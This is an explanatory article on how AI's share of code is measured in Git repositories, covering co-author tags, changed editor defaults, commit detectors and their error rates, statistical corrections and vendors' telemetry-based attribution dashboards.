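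VelvetShark, in *TIL*, a user's guide updated in November 2026, mentions three reasons for removing the tag: wanting to be the sole author of one's commits, having contribution requirements at work, and not wanting an AI to appear among a repository's contributors. Removal affects only new commits, so if a whole team started removing the tag in November, the history would look as if the team had stopped using AI that month.

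By contrast, OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex shows the feature that adds tags as off, and users have to enable it. They can then reword the tag or, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, remove it by leaving the text empty. This is consistent with a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, in which someone analysing AI-assisted commits could find no marker on those from Codex. A company that moved its engineers from Claude Code to Codex could therefore see its tagged commits nearly disappear while agents wrote as much code as before.

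The setting can also vary with the kind of work. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026), a third-party guide, shows a configuration that signs commits from automated pipelines as "Codex CI" and leaves exploratory work unsigned. In a research codebase, this would hide AI's part in the experimental code, which is often what people most want to measure.

Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, can appear as a co-author with the address `cursoragent@cursor.com`. Its agent may also put a link to Cursor's site in the pull request. GitHub's Copilot agent can make commits under its own name, so it appears in the author field. When Copilot only suggests code to someone typing in an editor, the person makes the commit, and Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from the repository that anyone used Copilot. However, an editor can add its own tag, as one did in 2026.

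Projects can prevent tags through written instructions as well as through settings. Robbes and colleagues also found guidance files, which agents read before starting work, that forbid the agent to sign commits under any circumstances.

### When Visual Studio Code changed its default

In March 2026, version 1.110 of Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code (VS Code), introduced a setting called `git.addAICoAuthor`, which is meant to name Copilot as co-author of commits that include AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the setting was off at first, and a Microsoft product manager submitted a change to the default in April. The German technology site heise tried version 1.118 and found the setting on, with the value "chatAndAgent".

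Users objected to the lack of notice and, more seriously, several complained that VS Code was naming Copilot on commits for which they hadn't used it, as heise's *WTF* reports. It's FOSS reports that this happened even with Copilot disabled. Microsoft then reversed the change. Anyone whose editor still adds the tag can set `git.addAICoAuthor` to "off".

A person inspecting commits by hand would probably miss a false tag of this kind, because they would see Copilot's name and have no reason to doubt it. Hora and Robbes studied commits from 2025, so this episode doesn't affect their result, but the same check would be less reliable on commits from the spring of 2026.

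The episode also shows that a change in the default setting can be mistaken for a change in the AI share. Suppose a team makes 1,000 commits a month, and Copilot contributes to 300 of them. In the first month the setting is off by default, but a few developers have turned it on, and 30 of the 300 get tags. In the second month it is on for everyone, so all 300 get tags, and so do 50 commits that people wrote alone. The tagged share rises from 3% to 35% although the team has worked in the same way. If Microsoft then turns the default off, the tagged share falls, and an outsider might conclude that the team had tried Copilot and stopped using it.

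A commit doesn't record which editor or version produced it, so the history alone can't show whether a rise in tagged commits came from a changed default setting. A company can keep a list of the dates when its tools' defaults changed and mark them on any chart of tagged commits. If the share of tagged commits jumps within days of an update, and only among people who installed it, the setting is the more likely cause.

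### Who discloses AI use, and how others respond

Developers' choices affect tag counts too. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) analysed 14,300 commits made between January 2023 and December 2025 in 7,393 GitHub repositories, using pattern-matching rules to sort the commit messages into four groups. Messages explicitly credited an AI tool with producing the work in 29.5% of commits, acknowledged a tool's help in 1.0%, only mentioned a tool in 64.8%, and contained no AI terms in 4.8%.

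Kraishan concludes that AI use is widespread, at 95.2% of commits, and that developers are strategically vague about it. The 95.2% can't show that use is widespread, because Kraishan found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools and related terms, so nearly all of them mention AI. The 29.5% isn't a disclosure rate either. A message such as "Adding Copilot support" counts as a mention, even though a person may have written that feature without AI, and the search misses developers who used an agent without mentioning it.

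The commit message gave explicit credit in 80.5% of commits that mentioned Claude, but in only 9.0% of those that mentioned Copilot and 8.6% of those that mentioned Cursor. Kraishan suggests that Claude users have developed a culture of transparency. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code adds the credit automatically and many people leave it there. Either way, a count of explicit credits across a mixed codebase would mostly measure how many people use Claude.

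Explicit credit also rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to about 40% of AI-mentioning commits in late 2025. Kraishan interprets this as developers settling on a norm of openness, helped by the growing use of Claude. Claude's growth could account for most of the rise, even if no individual developer became more open. If 70% of Claude commits and 8% of all others gave explicit credit, the overall rate would reach 40% once Claude accounted for just over half of the commits. The rise also seems too abrupt for a gradual change in norms, since the rate went from 6.0% in July 2025 to 58.9% in September.

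Kraishan also compared how people responded to the pull requests. Those with explicit credit received 3.68 comments on average, 21% more than the 3.05 for those that only mentioned a tool. The share of comments containing a question was also higher, at 38.4% against 31.2%, a relative difference of 23%. The tone was close to neutral in both groups. These effects are small, and which tool the developer named mattered far more than how explicit the credit was. Only 311 of the pull requests had explicit credit, and the two groups may contain different kinds of work, since a pull request that adds support for Copilot counts as a mention.

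If these results are roughly right, developers who hide their AI use to avoid a hostile reaction are mostly worrying unnecessarily. Still, answering a few more questions on every pull request takes time, and someone who makes twenty a week might turn off the tag for that reason alone. The findings may not apply to an AI company's private repositories, where everyone uses agents and colleagues have little reason to be curious. Kraishan meant to study established projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), but 92.8% of the commits in the final sample came from projects with fewer.

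### How much of a tagged commit is AI's work

Even a correct tag doesn't show how much the AI did. Claude Code's tag means that Claude made the commit, which it can do without writing any of the code. A developer could write 400 lines and ask Claude to commit them, and the commit would still list Claude as co-author. Some of the developers Baumann and colleagues studied typed all the code in a session themselves and used the agent to handle Git.

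At the other extreme, the agent might write all 400 lines after a one-sentence prompt, and the tag would be identical. Robbes and colleagues point out that a commit contains only the end result, so a reader can't tell whether a developer supervised the agent closely, edited its code or accepted everything unread. Comments on a pull request sometimes help, because reviewers and agents may discuss corrections there. The number of tagged commits is therefore a poor basis for estimating agents' autonomy, because a team could correct its agents half as often as before without changing the tags.

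### Proposals for richer records

A more detailed tag could fix part of this. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (Spinellis) proposes headers at the end of the commit message that list the tool, the model, a summary of the task, the prompts, the number of tokens and the AI's role. The role can be one or more of nine, including code generation, bug fixing, design and explanation, so a commit in which the AI only explained existing code would look different from one in which it wrote everything.

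In Spinellis's example, a developer asks Codex to add a small space below a title, sees the result and asks for a bigger one. The headers record both prompts, so a reader can see that the developer corrected the agent once. An ordinary co-author tag would have shown only that Codex was involved. The headers don't show how many lines each party wrote. Many companies also wouldn't want prompts from confidential research in a permanent history that every engineer can read. Spinellis allows for this by making the headers optional, and considers consistency within an organisation most important.

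Long headers would also clutter the history. Spinellis suggests using Git notes instead, which attach text to a commit without changing its message. But Git doesn't send notes to a shared repository by default, and squashing a pull request can leave them attached to commits outside the main history. A company that relied on notes would need to set up its tools to copy them.

Other proposals change only the wording. The coding agent Crush used to have an on/off setting for co-author tags. Amolith replaced it with a choice of tag styles in *feat(config): migrate deprecated co_authored_by*, and the commit that made this change is signed "Assisted-by: Claude Sonnet 4.5 via Crush". This tag names both the model and the tool and, like the "ai-assisted-by" tag in Apache's draft guidance, avoids the word "author". The draft also recommends an "Apache-ai" tag for commits in which AI played a significant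 role. Contributors largely decide for themselves what counts as significant, so two people with the same working habits could tag very different numbers of commits.

A search for "co-authored-by" misses commits tagged "Assisted-by", so a project that adopts this newer, more accurate term will seem to use less AI until analysts update their searches.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

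In the hypothetical month, the repository gained 100 commits and 10,000 lines, and an agent drafted or fully wrote 8,000 of those lines. Suppose 60 of the commits have AI co-author tags.

| | Commits | Lines | Lines AI wrote | Lines AI did not write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 60 | 6,500 | 6,000 | 500 |
| Untagged | 40 | 3,500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Counting tagged commits gives an AI share of 60%, and counting all the lines in those commits gives 65%, but the agent wrote 80%.

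The line count is wrong in two ways. It misses the 2,000 AI-written lines in untagged commits, which lowers the share by 20 percentage points. It also credits AI with 500 lines that only happen to be in tagged commits, which raises the share by 5 points. Starting from the true figure, 80 − 20 + 5 = 65. In general:

Share from tags = true AI share − AI lines in untagged commits + other lines in tagged commits

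with each term as a fraction of all lines.

Because the errors have opposite signs, they can cancel. If the tagged commits had contained 2,000 lines that AI didn't write instead of 500, and AI had written every line in the untagged commits, tags would have given the correct share of 80% while misattributing 4,000 of the 10,000 lines. A tag count that agrees with another estimate may therefore still be a bad measure, and it could diverge from the true figure as soon as one of the errors changes.

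Better tagging can also make the total worse. Say the 2,000 missed lines are in 25 of the untagged commits, which contain 3,000 lines. If the company fixes its settings so that every commit with any AI-written code gets a tag, there would be 85 tagged commits with 9,500 lines, and the share from tags would be 95%. This removes the missing-tag error, but AI now gets credit for 1,500 lines it didn't write. The estimate has gone from 15 points too low to 15 points too high, so someone who compared the two figures would see AI's share rise by 30 points even though its work hadn't changed.

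Counting every line in tagged commits as AI-written wrongly includes lines that people wrote and misses AI-written lines in untagged commits. An auditor can estimate how many lines were wrongly included by checking tool logs for a sample of tagged commits. To find the missed lines, the auditor has to search the untagged commits.

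## Looking for AI commits that carry no tag

An analyst can look for AI work among untagged commits by training a detector, a program that scores how closely a commit resembles an agent's work. Detectors can help audit tags and estimate how many commits agents made, but they are wrong too often to establish who made a particular commit.

Checking for configuration files is an easier way to decide where to look first. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. In its April 2026 data, 21,078 projects contained configuration files for Claude, and about 64% of those also had commits with signs of Claude's involvement. The remaining projects are worth checking for untagged AI commits.

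### Training a detector on tagged commits

A detector needs labeled examples, and the analyst can get these from tags by treating tagged commits as AI work and untagged ones as human work. The analyst then deletes the tags, so that the detector can't rely on them, and fits a model to separate the two groups using what is left.

Horikawa, Li and colleagues did this in *Agent or Human?* (October 2026) with 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established public repositories. They recognised Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules by the accounts that made the commits, and Claude Code by its co-author tag. This gave them about 170,000 agent commits, 83% of them from Claude Code. They counted all other commits as human, except those by ordinary bots, such as bots that update software dependencies.

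They left out Codex. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of fixes to agents' pull requests, found that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carry any marker. If developers in the 1,226 repositories used Codex, most of its commits would have counted as human.

To hide the tags, Horikawa and colleagues deleted attribution lines, standard templates and links to the tools, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They calculated 39 features of each commit and dropped those that overlapped, leaving 32. The original 39 included the length of the message, the size of the change, and the indentation and naming style of the code. One type of detector combined the remaining features using many small decision trees. Another, called TF-IDF, instead weighted the words in the message and code by how distinctive they were.

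### How often the detectors were right

The standard measure of how well a detector ranks commits is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen agent commit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. To flag commits, the analyst must also choose a threshold score. Precision is the fraction of flagged commits that agents made, and recall is the fraction of agents' commits that the detector flags.

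Horikawa and colleagues tested their detectors on repositories that they had kept out of training. Agents made 5.9% of the 2.7 million test commits.

| What the detector used | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 features | 0.792 | 18% | 47% |
| Words in the message and code | 0.859 | 33% | 50% |
| Words in the message only | 0.859 | 32% | 53% |
| Words in the code only | 0.716 | 15% | 39% |

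Most of the flagged commits were human, despite an AUC of 0.859. Agents made 59 of every 1,000 commits. The most precise detector flagged about 88 of every 1,000, of which 29 were by agents and 59 by people. Flagging only the 1% of commits that the feature-based detector scored highest raised its precision from 18% to 31.6%, but caught only 5.3% of the agents' commits.

Most of the signal comes from the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, while the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared only commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the feature-based detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, because the detector had mostly been recognising long messages and large changes. If an agent writes the code and a person commits it with a one-line message, such a detector will probably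 miss it.

More capable models don't solve this. The language model gpt-6-sol, given 16 labelled examples, reached an AUC of 0.802 on a sample of 4,000 commits. That was not clearly better than the decision trees, which reached 0.783.

Detectors also did badly on agents missing from their training data, so a company that adopts a new agent can't rely on its old detector to find that agent's commits. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by removing one agent at a time from the training data, along with every repository it appeared in. The feature-based detector's AUC was then about 0.70 for both Claude Code and Copilot, and the word-based detector's was 0.524 for Claude Code, barely above chance. With a threshold chosen using the other agents, the feature-based detector found 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. The AUCs for Cursor, Devin and Jules were around 0.9, but those tests included few agent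 commits, and the training data included many of Claude Code's long messages.

Accuracy changes over time, too. A detector trained once, on commits from June 2025, had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 that July, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026, possibly because fewer Copilot messages contained a standard "Initial plan" line during the dip. For Claude Code, the word-based detector's AUC fell from 0.733 to 0.631 over the 13 months, and training on data up to July 2026 raised it to 0.801. A company that counts flagged commits every month could therefore see the number fall because a message template changed.

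### Telling known agents apart

Agent fingerprinting, which identifies the agent behind a piece of work by the agent's habits, has a much higher reported accuracy. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) reported that a classifier could do this with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

This task is easier because all 33,580 pull requests in the study came from one of five known agents, so the classifier only had to choose among the five. It would have assigned even a person's pull request to one of them. Pull requests also contain more evidence than single commits, and some agents have regular habits. Copilot, for example, opens 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan".

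The 97.2% F1 is also an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex made 65% of them. The classifier recognised 99% of Codex's pull requests but only 57% of Claude Code's. Giving each agent equal weight would lower the average to about 89%.

In *AgenTag* (August 2026), Ghaleb took on the harder question of distinguishing AI pull requests from human ones, adding 6,618 that the dataset labelled as human. The new classifier achieved an F1 of 0.89 on a sample with equal numbers of each. A detector that works well on such a sample can have low precision where agents are rare.

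### Why precision depends on the AI share

Suppose a detector catches 60% of AI commits (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 10% of human ones (its false-positive rate). The table applies it to 1,000 commits in two codebases.

| | 5.9% of commits are AI-made | 80% of commits are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI commits flagged | 35 | 480 |
| Human commits flagged | 94 | 20 |
| AI commits missed | 24 | 320 |
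| Human commits left alone | 847 | 180 |
| Precision | 27% | 96% |

The detector is equally good in both. Precision is low in the first codebase because there are so many human commits to flag by mistake. In general:

Precision = (true-positive rate × AI share) ÷ (true-positive rate × AI share + false-positive rate × human share)

Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests, as in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*. A positive result for a rare disease is often a false alarm, even if the test is fairly accurate.

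At a company where AI writes most of the code, 96% of the commits that the detector flags are AI-made, but so are 320 of the 500 that it doesn't flag. Trusting the detector on every commit would give the right answer for 660 commits out of 1,000, while calling every commit AI-made would give the right answer for 800. In the other codebase, calling every commit human would be right for 941 commits out of 1,000, compared with 882 for the detector.

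### Correcting the total

An analyst who only wants a total doesn't need to know which commits the detector got wrong. The flagged share is a mixture of AI commits that it caught and human commits that it flagged by mistake:

Flagged share = true-positive rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

True share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

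If the same detector flags 45% of commits, the true share is (0.45 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 70%. This formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and was published in 1978.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) used this correction to estimate how much of the Python code on GitHub was AI-written. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions and applied it to 31 million functions. The corrected AI share for US developers rose from about zero in 2020, as expected, to 30.1% in December 2024. The version published in *Science* (2026) gives 29%.

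The correction works best with large numbers of commits. In the invented month, 40 commits had no tag and 25 of those contained AI-written code. On average, the detector would flag 16 or 17 of the 40, and the formula would correct that to about 25. With so few commits, though, chance could easily move the estimate by 10 in either direction. With 4,000 untagged commits in the same proportions, the estimate would usually fall within about 110 of the correct 2,500.

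The error rates also have to be estimated from enough examples. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with a prevalence anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Much of this uncertainty arose because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people.

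### Borrowed error rates

Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates used in the formula must hold for the population under study. Suppose the detector caught 60% of AI commits in the repositories where someone tested it but catches only 50% in the company's own. If it flags 45% of the company's commits, the true share is 88%, but the formula with the 60% rate gives 70%, and the analyst would see nothing suspicious in that result. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible share, below zero or above 100%, which shows that the rates or the data are wrong.

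Comparisons between teams or months are even less reliable. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) simulated an automated grader that was better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one AI model than for another. When the difference was large, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison less accurate than using the raw scores. A company could make this mistake when comparing a team whose agents write its commit messages with a team that writes its own.

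The same problem affects any detector trained on tagged commits. An agent usually writes the messages for the commits it tags, while many commits are untagged because a person made them by hand and wrote the messages. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that finding commits with hidden signatures is a different task from finding undisclosed AI use. If the detector catches 60% of tagged commits but only 30% of untagged AI work, it will flag about 9 of the 40 untagged commits in the invented month. The formula then gives 10 AI commits instead of 25.

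The remedy is to measure the error rates on a random sample of the company's own untagged commits, using tool logs or developers' recollections to establish who wrote them. The sample has to be random because commits whose authorship is easy to check may also be easy to classify.

### Hidden AI work among the "human" examples

Untagged commits are poor examples of human work, because some of them are the AI commits the analyst is trying to find. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use in 334 of the 6,618 "human" pull requests, or 5%. The true proportion is probably higher, because this count misses AI use that left no sign.

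Hidden AI work makes a detector look worse than it is, because the analyst counts correct detections as false positives. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, worked out the size of this effect for cases where the hidden examples resemble the known ones. If 20% of the "human" examples are really AI-made, a detector with a false-positive rate of 10% will appear to have one of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Putting 20% into the correction turns a flagged share of 45% into a true share of 62.5% instead of 70%. More generally, if h is the hidden AI fraction of the "human" examples, the formula gives:

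Estimated share = (true share − h) ÷ (1 − h)

An analyst auditing tags might use a random sample of a company's untagged commits as the "human" examples, then use the detector to estimate what share of all the company's untagged commits are AI-made. The true share then equals h, so the estimate is zero, however much AI work there is.

Daniotti and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by taking human code from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. But people's habits change. Horikawa and colleagues found that human commit messages had grown longer since 2020–21 and that human changes had grown larger. A detector trained on old commits may therefore flag recent human work just because it is recent. The AUC of Horikawa and colleagues' detector rose from 0.792 to 0.841 when they compared agents' commits with human ones from 2023–24, but some of the gain probably came from telling the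 periods apart.

### Auditing tags without judging individual commits

An auditor can use a detector to decide which untagged work to check first. *AgenTag*'s classifier had no access to explicit signs of AI use, yet 39% of the pull requests labeled "human" that it scored above 0.9 contained such signs, compared with 5% of all pull requests labeled "human". An auditor who started with the highest scores would find missing labels almost eight times as fast as one who picked at random.

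A high score is still weak evidence about any one change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said AI had provided only autocompletion, and the commits carried no agent's signature. A detector might well give such a large change a high score, but people make large changes too. Settling the question would require a record made while the contributor was writing the code.

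## Matching tool logs to merged code and counting human edits

Many coding tools record telemetry while someone writes code, which can include the text the AI generated, the file it went into and the time. A company can compare these logs with the code it later merges and count the lines that came from the AI, whether or not anyone kept the co-author tags. Outsiders rarely can, because they don't have the logs. Robbes and colleagues note that telemetry studies need a carefully controlled deployment, such as a company studying a tool it built itself.

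### How a merged line gets credited to AI

Anthropic publishes the rules its dashboard for business customers uses to credit merged lines to Claude Code. When a team merges a pull request, the software extracts the added lines and finds Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it. It then compares the added lines with the text Claude produced in those sessions and counts the matches.

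Before comparing lines, the software normalises them to remove differences that shouldn't affect the result. It trims the spaces at either end, reduces multiple spaces to one, standardises quotation marks and converts everything to lowercase. If an agent wrote `split = "Test"` and a formatter later changed the double quotation marks to single ones and indented the line further, the two versions would still match.

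Code that Claude Code wrote and a developer then edited still counts as Claude Code's unless the two versions differ by more than 20%. Anthropic says it uses several matching strategies but doesn't describe them, so a customer couldn't reproduce the count.

The software ignores lines of three characters or fewer, because a line with only a closing bracket would match almost any session. It also ignores build output, recorded test data, lines of more than 1,000 characters, and lock files, which list the exact versions of a project's dependencies.

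Anthropic describes the result as a deliberate underestimate. The dashboard covers only people who use Claude Code through their company's claude.ai account, and only repositories on github.com. It leaves out use through Anthropic's developer console or other companies' integrations. The time window could also matter a great deal in research, where code may sit on a branch while people run experiments with it. If an agent writes a data filter on 1 March and the team merges it on 25 March, the session is 24 days old, and the dashboard doesn't attribute the filter to Claude.

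Even these conservative rules can credit AI with a person's work. If Claude writes `return results` in one part of a file and a person types the same line in another, the text of the two lines is identical, so the person's line may be credited to Claude. The matching also doesn't account for branches, so a line a person typed could match one Claude wrote on a branch the team abandoned.

When Anthropic launched these metrics, it reported in *Comprendere l'impatto di Claude Code con le metriche di contribuzione*, the Italian launch page, that its teams were writing 70–90% of their code "with Claude Code assistance". "Assistance" sounds broader than what the software counts, which is only matching text.

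Cursor's *Usage Analytics* describes a different method, in which the editor stores a signature of every line its AI suggests and compares these with the signatures of lines in later commits by the same author. Cursor warns that automatic formatting can break the match. Commits made through its command-line tool must also be scored on the machine where the code was written, which could cause trouble for researchers who write code on a laptop and commit it from a computing cluster.

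Cursor's dashboard labels everything it can't match as "Other". Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API*, which lets customers export the data, counts those lines as "non-AI". One sample commit there adds 120 lines, of which 50 came from autocompletion and 40 from the agent, so the export lists the other 30 as non-AI. Cursor's line-by-line view has only the labels Tab (its autocompletion), Agent and Human. If someone pastes in a function from ChatGPT, the dashboard correctly labels it "Other", but the export wrongly labels it "non-AI" and the line-by-line view presumably mislabels it "Human".

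The export also hides some errors because it never reports fewer than zero non-AI lines. If double counting produced 130 AI lines for a commit that added 120, the customer would see zero non-AI lines instead of an impossible −10.

### Accepted suggestions and typed characters

Before agents, most logged AI code came from autocompletion, which suggests text for a programmer to accept or ignore. For this kind of tool, Google published an exact definition in *AI in software engineering at Google*:

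AI share = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

Google's measure of AI's share of code leaves copied and pasted characters out of the denominator. Suppose a file gains 3,000 characters from accepted AI suggestions, 3,000 typed characters and 4,000 pasted ones. Google's ratio would be 50%, but AI's share of all the added text would be 30% if people wrote the pasted code and 70% if it came from a chatbot. Leaving out pasted text is sensible when programmers are mostly rearranging their own code, but less so when they copy from chatbots.

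The ratio measures what happened in the editor, which may differ from what ended up in the code. If someone accepts a 100-character suggestion, deletes it and types 100 characters instead, the ratio is 50% even though no AI text remains. The ratio also rises if the logs miss some of the typing. If AI supplied 4,000 characters and people typed 6,000, the ratio should be 40%. But if people typed 3,000 of the 6,000 in an editor that keeps no logs, the ratio comes out as 4,000 ÷ 7,000, or 57%.

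Google now reports the share of new code that AI generates and engineers then review. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, that share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in fall 2025 and has since reached 75%. This description suits agents better than the old formula, because an agent can write a whole file without anyone accepting a suggestion. It is also much vaguer, so some of the increase could come from a change in what Google counts.

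The AI share of code is different from the acceptance rate, the fraction of suggestions that programmers accept, though people sometimes confuse the two. At Meta, programmers accepted 22% of the suggestions from CodeCompose, an internal tool that generated 8% of the company's code, according to a study that Robbes and colleagues cite. Showing only high-confidence suggestions could raise a tool's acceptance rate while reducing the amount of code it contributes.

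Agents make acceptance harder to define. GitHub's usage metrics for Copilot include lines suggested and lines added, but "added" means added to the editor, and people may never merge those lines. Copilot's agent edits files without asking anyone to accept each change, so GitHub counts its edits as lines added but not as lines suggested. If people accept 300 of 1,000 suggested lines and the agent adds another 5,000, dividing lines added by lines suggested gives an "acceptance rate" of 530%. GitHub's usage reports also always showed zero suggested lines for Copilot's command-line tool until GitHub fixed the error in July, as announced in *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026).

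Accepted lines are also a poor substitute for merged ones. Swarmia, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, warns its customers that an engineer could accept 200 lines from Claude Code while making a 10-line pull request. Dividing accepted lines by merged lines would give an AI share of 2,000%, which is obviously wrong. If the engineer had also typed and merged another 390 lines, the same calculation would give 50%, which is believable but still wrong, because AI could have written at most 10 of the 400 merged lines.

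### Which way the errors push

The same gap in the logs can affect the two kinds of calculation differently. Line matching takes its total from the repository, so it includes people's typing wherever they did it, while the character ratio takes its total from the logs, so it includes only logged typing.

| What happens | Matched lines ÷ merged lines | Accepted ÷ accepted and typed characters |
|---|---|---|
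| People use an AI tool that keeps no logs | Too low | Too low |
| People paste code from a chatbot | Too low | Too low |
| A formatter changes the agent's lines too much to match | Too low | No effect |
| An agent moves code that people wrote | Too high | No effect |
| People accept suggestions and later delete them | No effect | Too high |
| People type in an editor that keeps no logs | No effect | Too high |

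Moved code can raise or lower a matched-line share. A comparison of two versions of a project normally shows a moved line as deleted in one place and added in another. If an agent reorganises a repository and moves 300 lines that people typed in 2022, the lines look new and all appear in the agent's log. If a person moves 300 of the agent's lines into a file that the agent never edited, Anthropic's search by file won't find them.

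How tool logs count pasted code depends on small details of how people work. In Copilot's metrics, clicking the Copy button next to a block of code counts as accepting it, but selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C doesn't. Clicking the button counts even if the person never pastes the code.

### Why Windsurf's percentage is usually near 90

Windsurf is a code editor with an agent called Cascade. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* explains how the company calculates AI's share of the code that Windsurf users commit:

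Percentage of code written = 100 × W ÷ (W + D)

W is the number of bytes (roughly, characters) that came from AI results the developer accepted, and D is the number the developer typed. Windsurf counts both when the developer commits, so text deleted before then doesn't inflate the result. If the developer edits the AI's code, the edited bytes count toward D. Windsurf counts large pastes and file moves toward neither.

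Cognition tells customers to expect the percentage to be 85% or more, and often 95% or more. In 2026, critics objected that it came out at about 85–95% however people used the tool, which would mean it depends more on the formula than on anyone's work.

According to Cognition, AI mostly writes boilerplate, the routine code that a program needs around its core logic, and boilerplate is commonly 10 or 100 times as long as the logic. If a person types 1,000 bytes of logic and the AI adds 10,000 bytes of boilerplate, the AI's share of the bytes is 91%. With 100,000 bytes of boilerplate it is 99%, though in both cases the person wrote all the difficult parts. Windsurf also counts documentation as code, and people use Cascade to produce a lot of it.

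Usage does affect the percentage, so the critics go too far if they mean it makes no difference. At Cognition, the figure was 95% in the Windsurf editor and 94% in a plugin that also has an agent, but only 41% in plugins without one. The percentage can therefore be used to distinguish people who use agents from people who use only autocompletion, but it can't vary much among people who all use agents.

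The measured AI share also depends heavily on what the software can record. Until 12 June 2025, Windsurf counted only accepted autocompletions as AI-written and left edits by its Cascade agent out of the total. Most customers saw an AI share of 30–50%. The new rule counts Cascade's edits as AI-written. If a developer typed 600 bytes, accepted 400 from autocompletion and had Cascade write 9,000, the old rule would give 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%, and the new rule 9,400 ÷ 10,000, or 94%. Cognition acknowledges that its customers' figures rose dramatically overnight.

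Cognition argues that the percentage is useful for tracking change, because a rise means customers are getting more value, and that the company can't manipulate it. One reason it gives is that shorter suggestions would lower W. By the same logic, longer suggestions would raise W, so a model that wrote wordier code would score better. Changes near the top of the scale are also hard to interpret. If a developer types 1,500 bytes and the AI writes 8,500, the score is 85%. If the AI writes 28,500 bytes the next month, the score rises to 95% even though the developer types the same amount.

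Cognition also passes on a rule of thumb that the overall productivity gain is about half the percentage of code written. For scores between 85% and 95%, the rule predicts gains of 42.5% to 47.5%, which is nearly the same for everyone.

### Recording authorship as the agent writes

If a tool records who wrote each line as it is written, there is no need to match text afterwards. Git AI, an open-source Git extension that is now part of OpenAI, works this way. Each time an agent edits a file or runs a command, Git AI compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It marks changes a person makes between the agent's actions as human. When someone commits the code, Git AI stores the results in a Git note.

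To avoid the drawbacks of Git notes described earlier, Git AI syncs its notes with the shared repository and rewrites them when someone squashes or reorders commits. Reformatting code doesn't change Git AI's attribution, though it can stop Cursor's signatures from matching. Git AI's listed limitations include losing track of files renamed with `git mv`, and teams that squash pull requests on GitHub's website need extra software to keep the records.

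According to Git AI's *CLI Reference*, the tool divides the lines that a commit adds into human, AI and unknown, which always add up to the total. If it marks 600 of 1,000 lines as AI, 250 as human and 150 as unknown, AI's share is between 60% and 75%, assuming the other labels are right. A tool that subtracts AI lines from the total and calls the rest human would hide this uncertainty by reporting 60% AI and 40% human. Git AI may still mislabel code pasted from a chatbot, because pasting between two of the agent's actions looks much like typing.

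Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft standard for records that different tools could share, adds a fourth label, "mixed", for AI text that a person edited and human text that an AI edited. The label doesn't show how much the person and the AI each contributed, so a company would still need a rule for turning mixed lines into a percentage. A record can also include a content hash, a short code calculated from the text, which helps software recognise a passage after someone moves it. The draft doesn't specify where to store the records or how to preserve them when developers rewrite a branch's history.

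Agent Trace also recommends crediting an agent with code generated by a script that the agent wrote. Anthropic's dashboard would exclude some of that code from its total because it skips build directories and several kinds of generated file. One company could therefore credit 500 generated lines to an agent under Agent Trace's rule, while another using the dashboard's rules left the same lines out of its count.

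### Lines that people edited

Git AI counts an edited line as the person's, while Anthropic's dashboard lets Claude keep the credit until the difference exceeds 20%.

A percentage difference needs a way to measure how far apart two lines are. Anthropic doesn't name its method, but a common one is edit distance, the smallest number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one line into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer line gives a percentage:

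Difference = edit distance ÷ length of the longer line

A percentage limit can credit the wrong contributor, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a script splits a set of arithmetic problems into two parts, the first for training and the second for testing. If an agent writes `test = parts[0]`, the script tests the model on problems it has already seen, because the code numbers the parts from zero. A researcher notices and changes one character, making the line `test = parts[1]` and the experiment valid.

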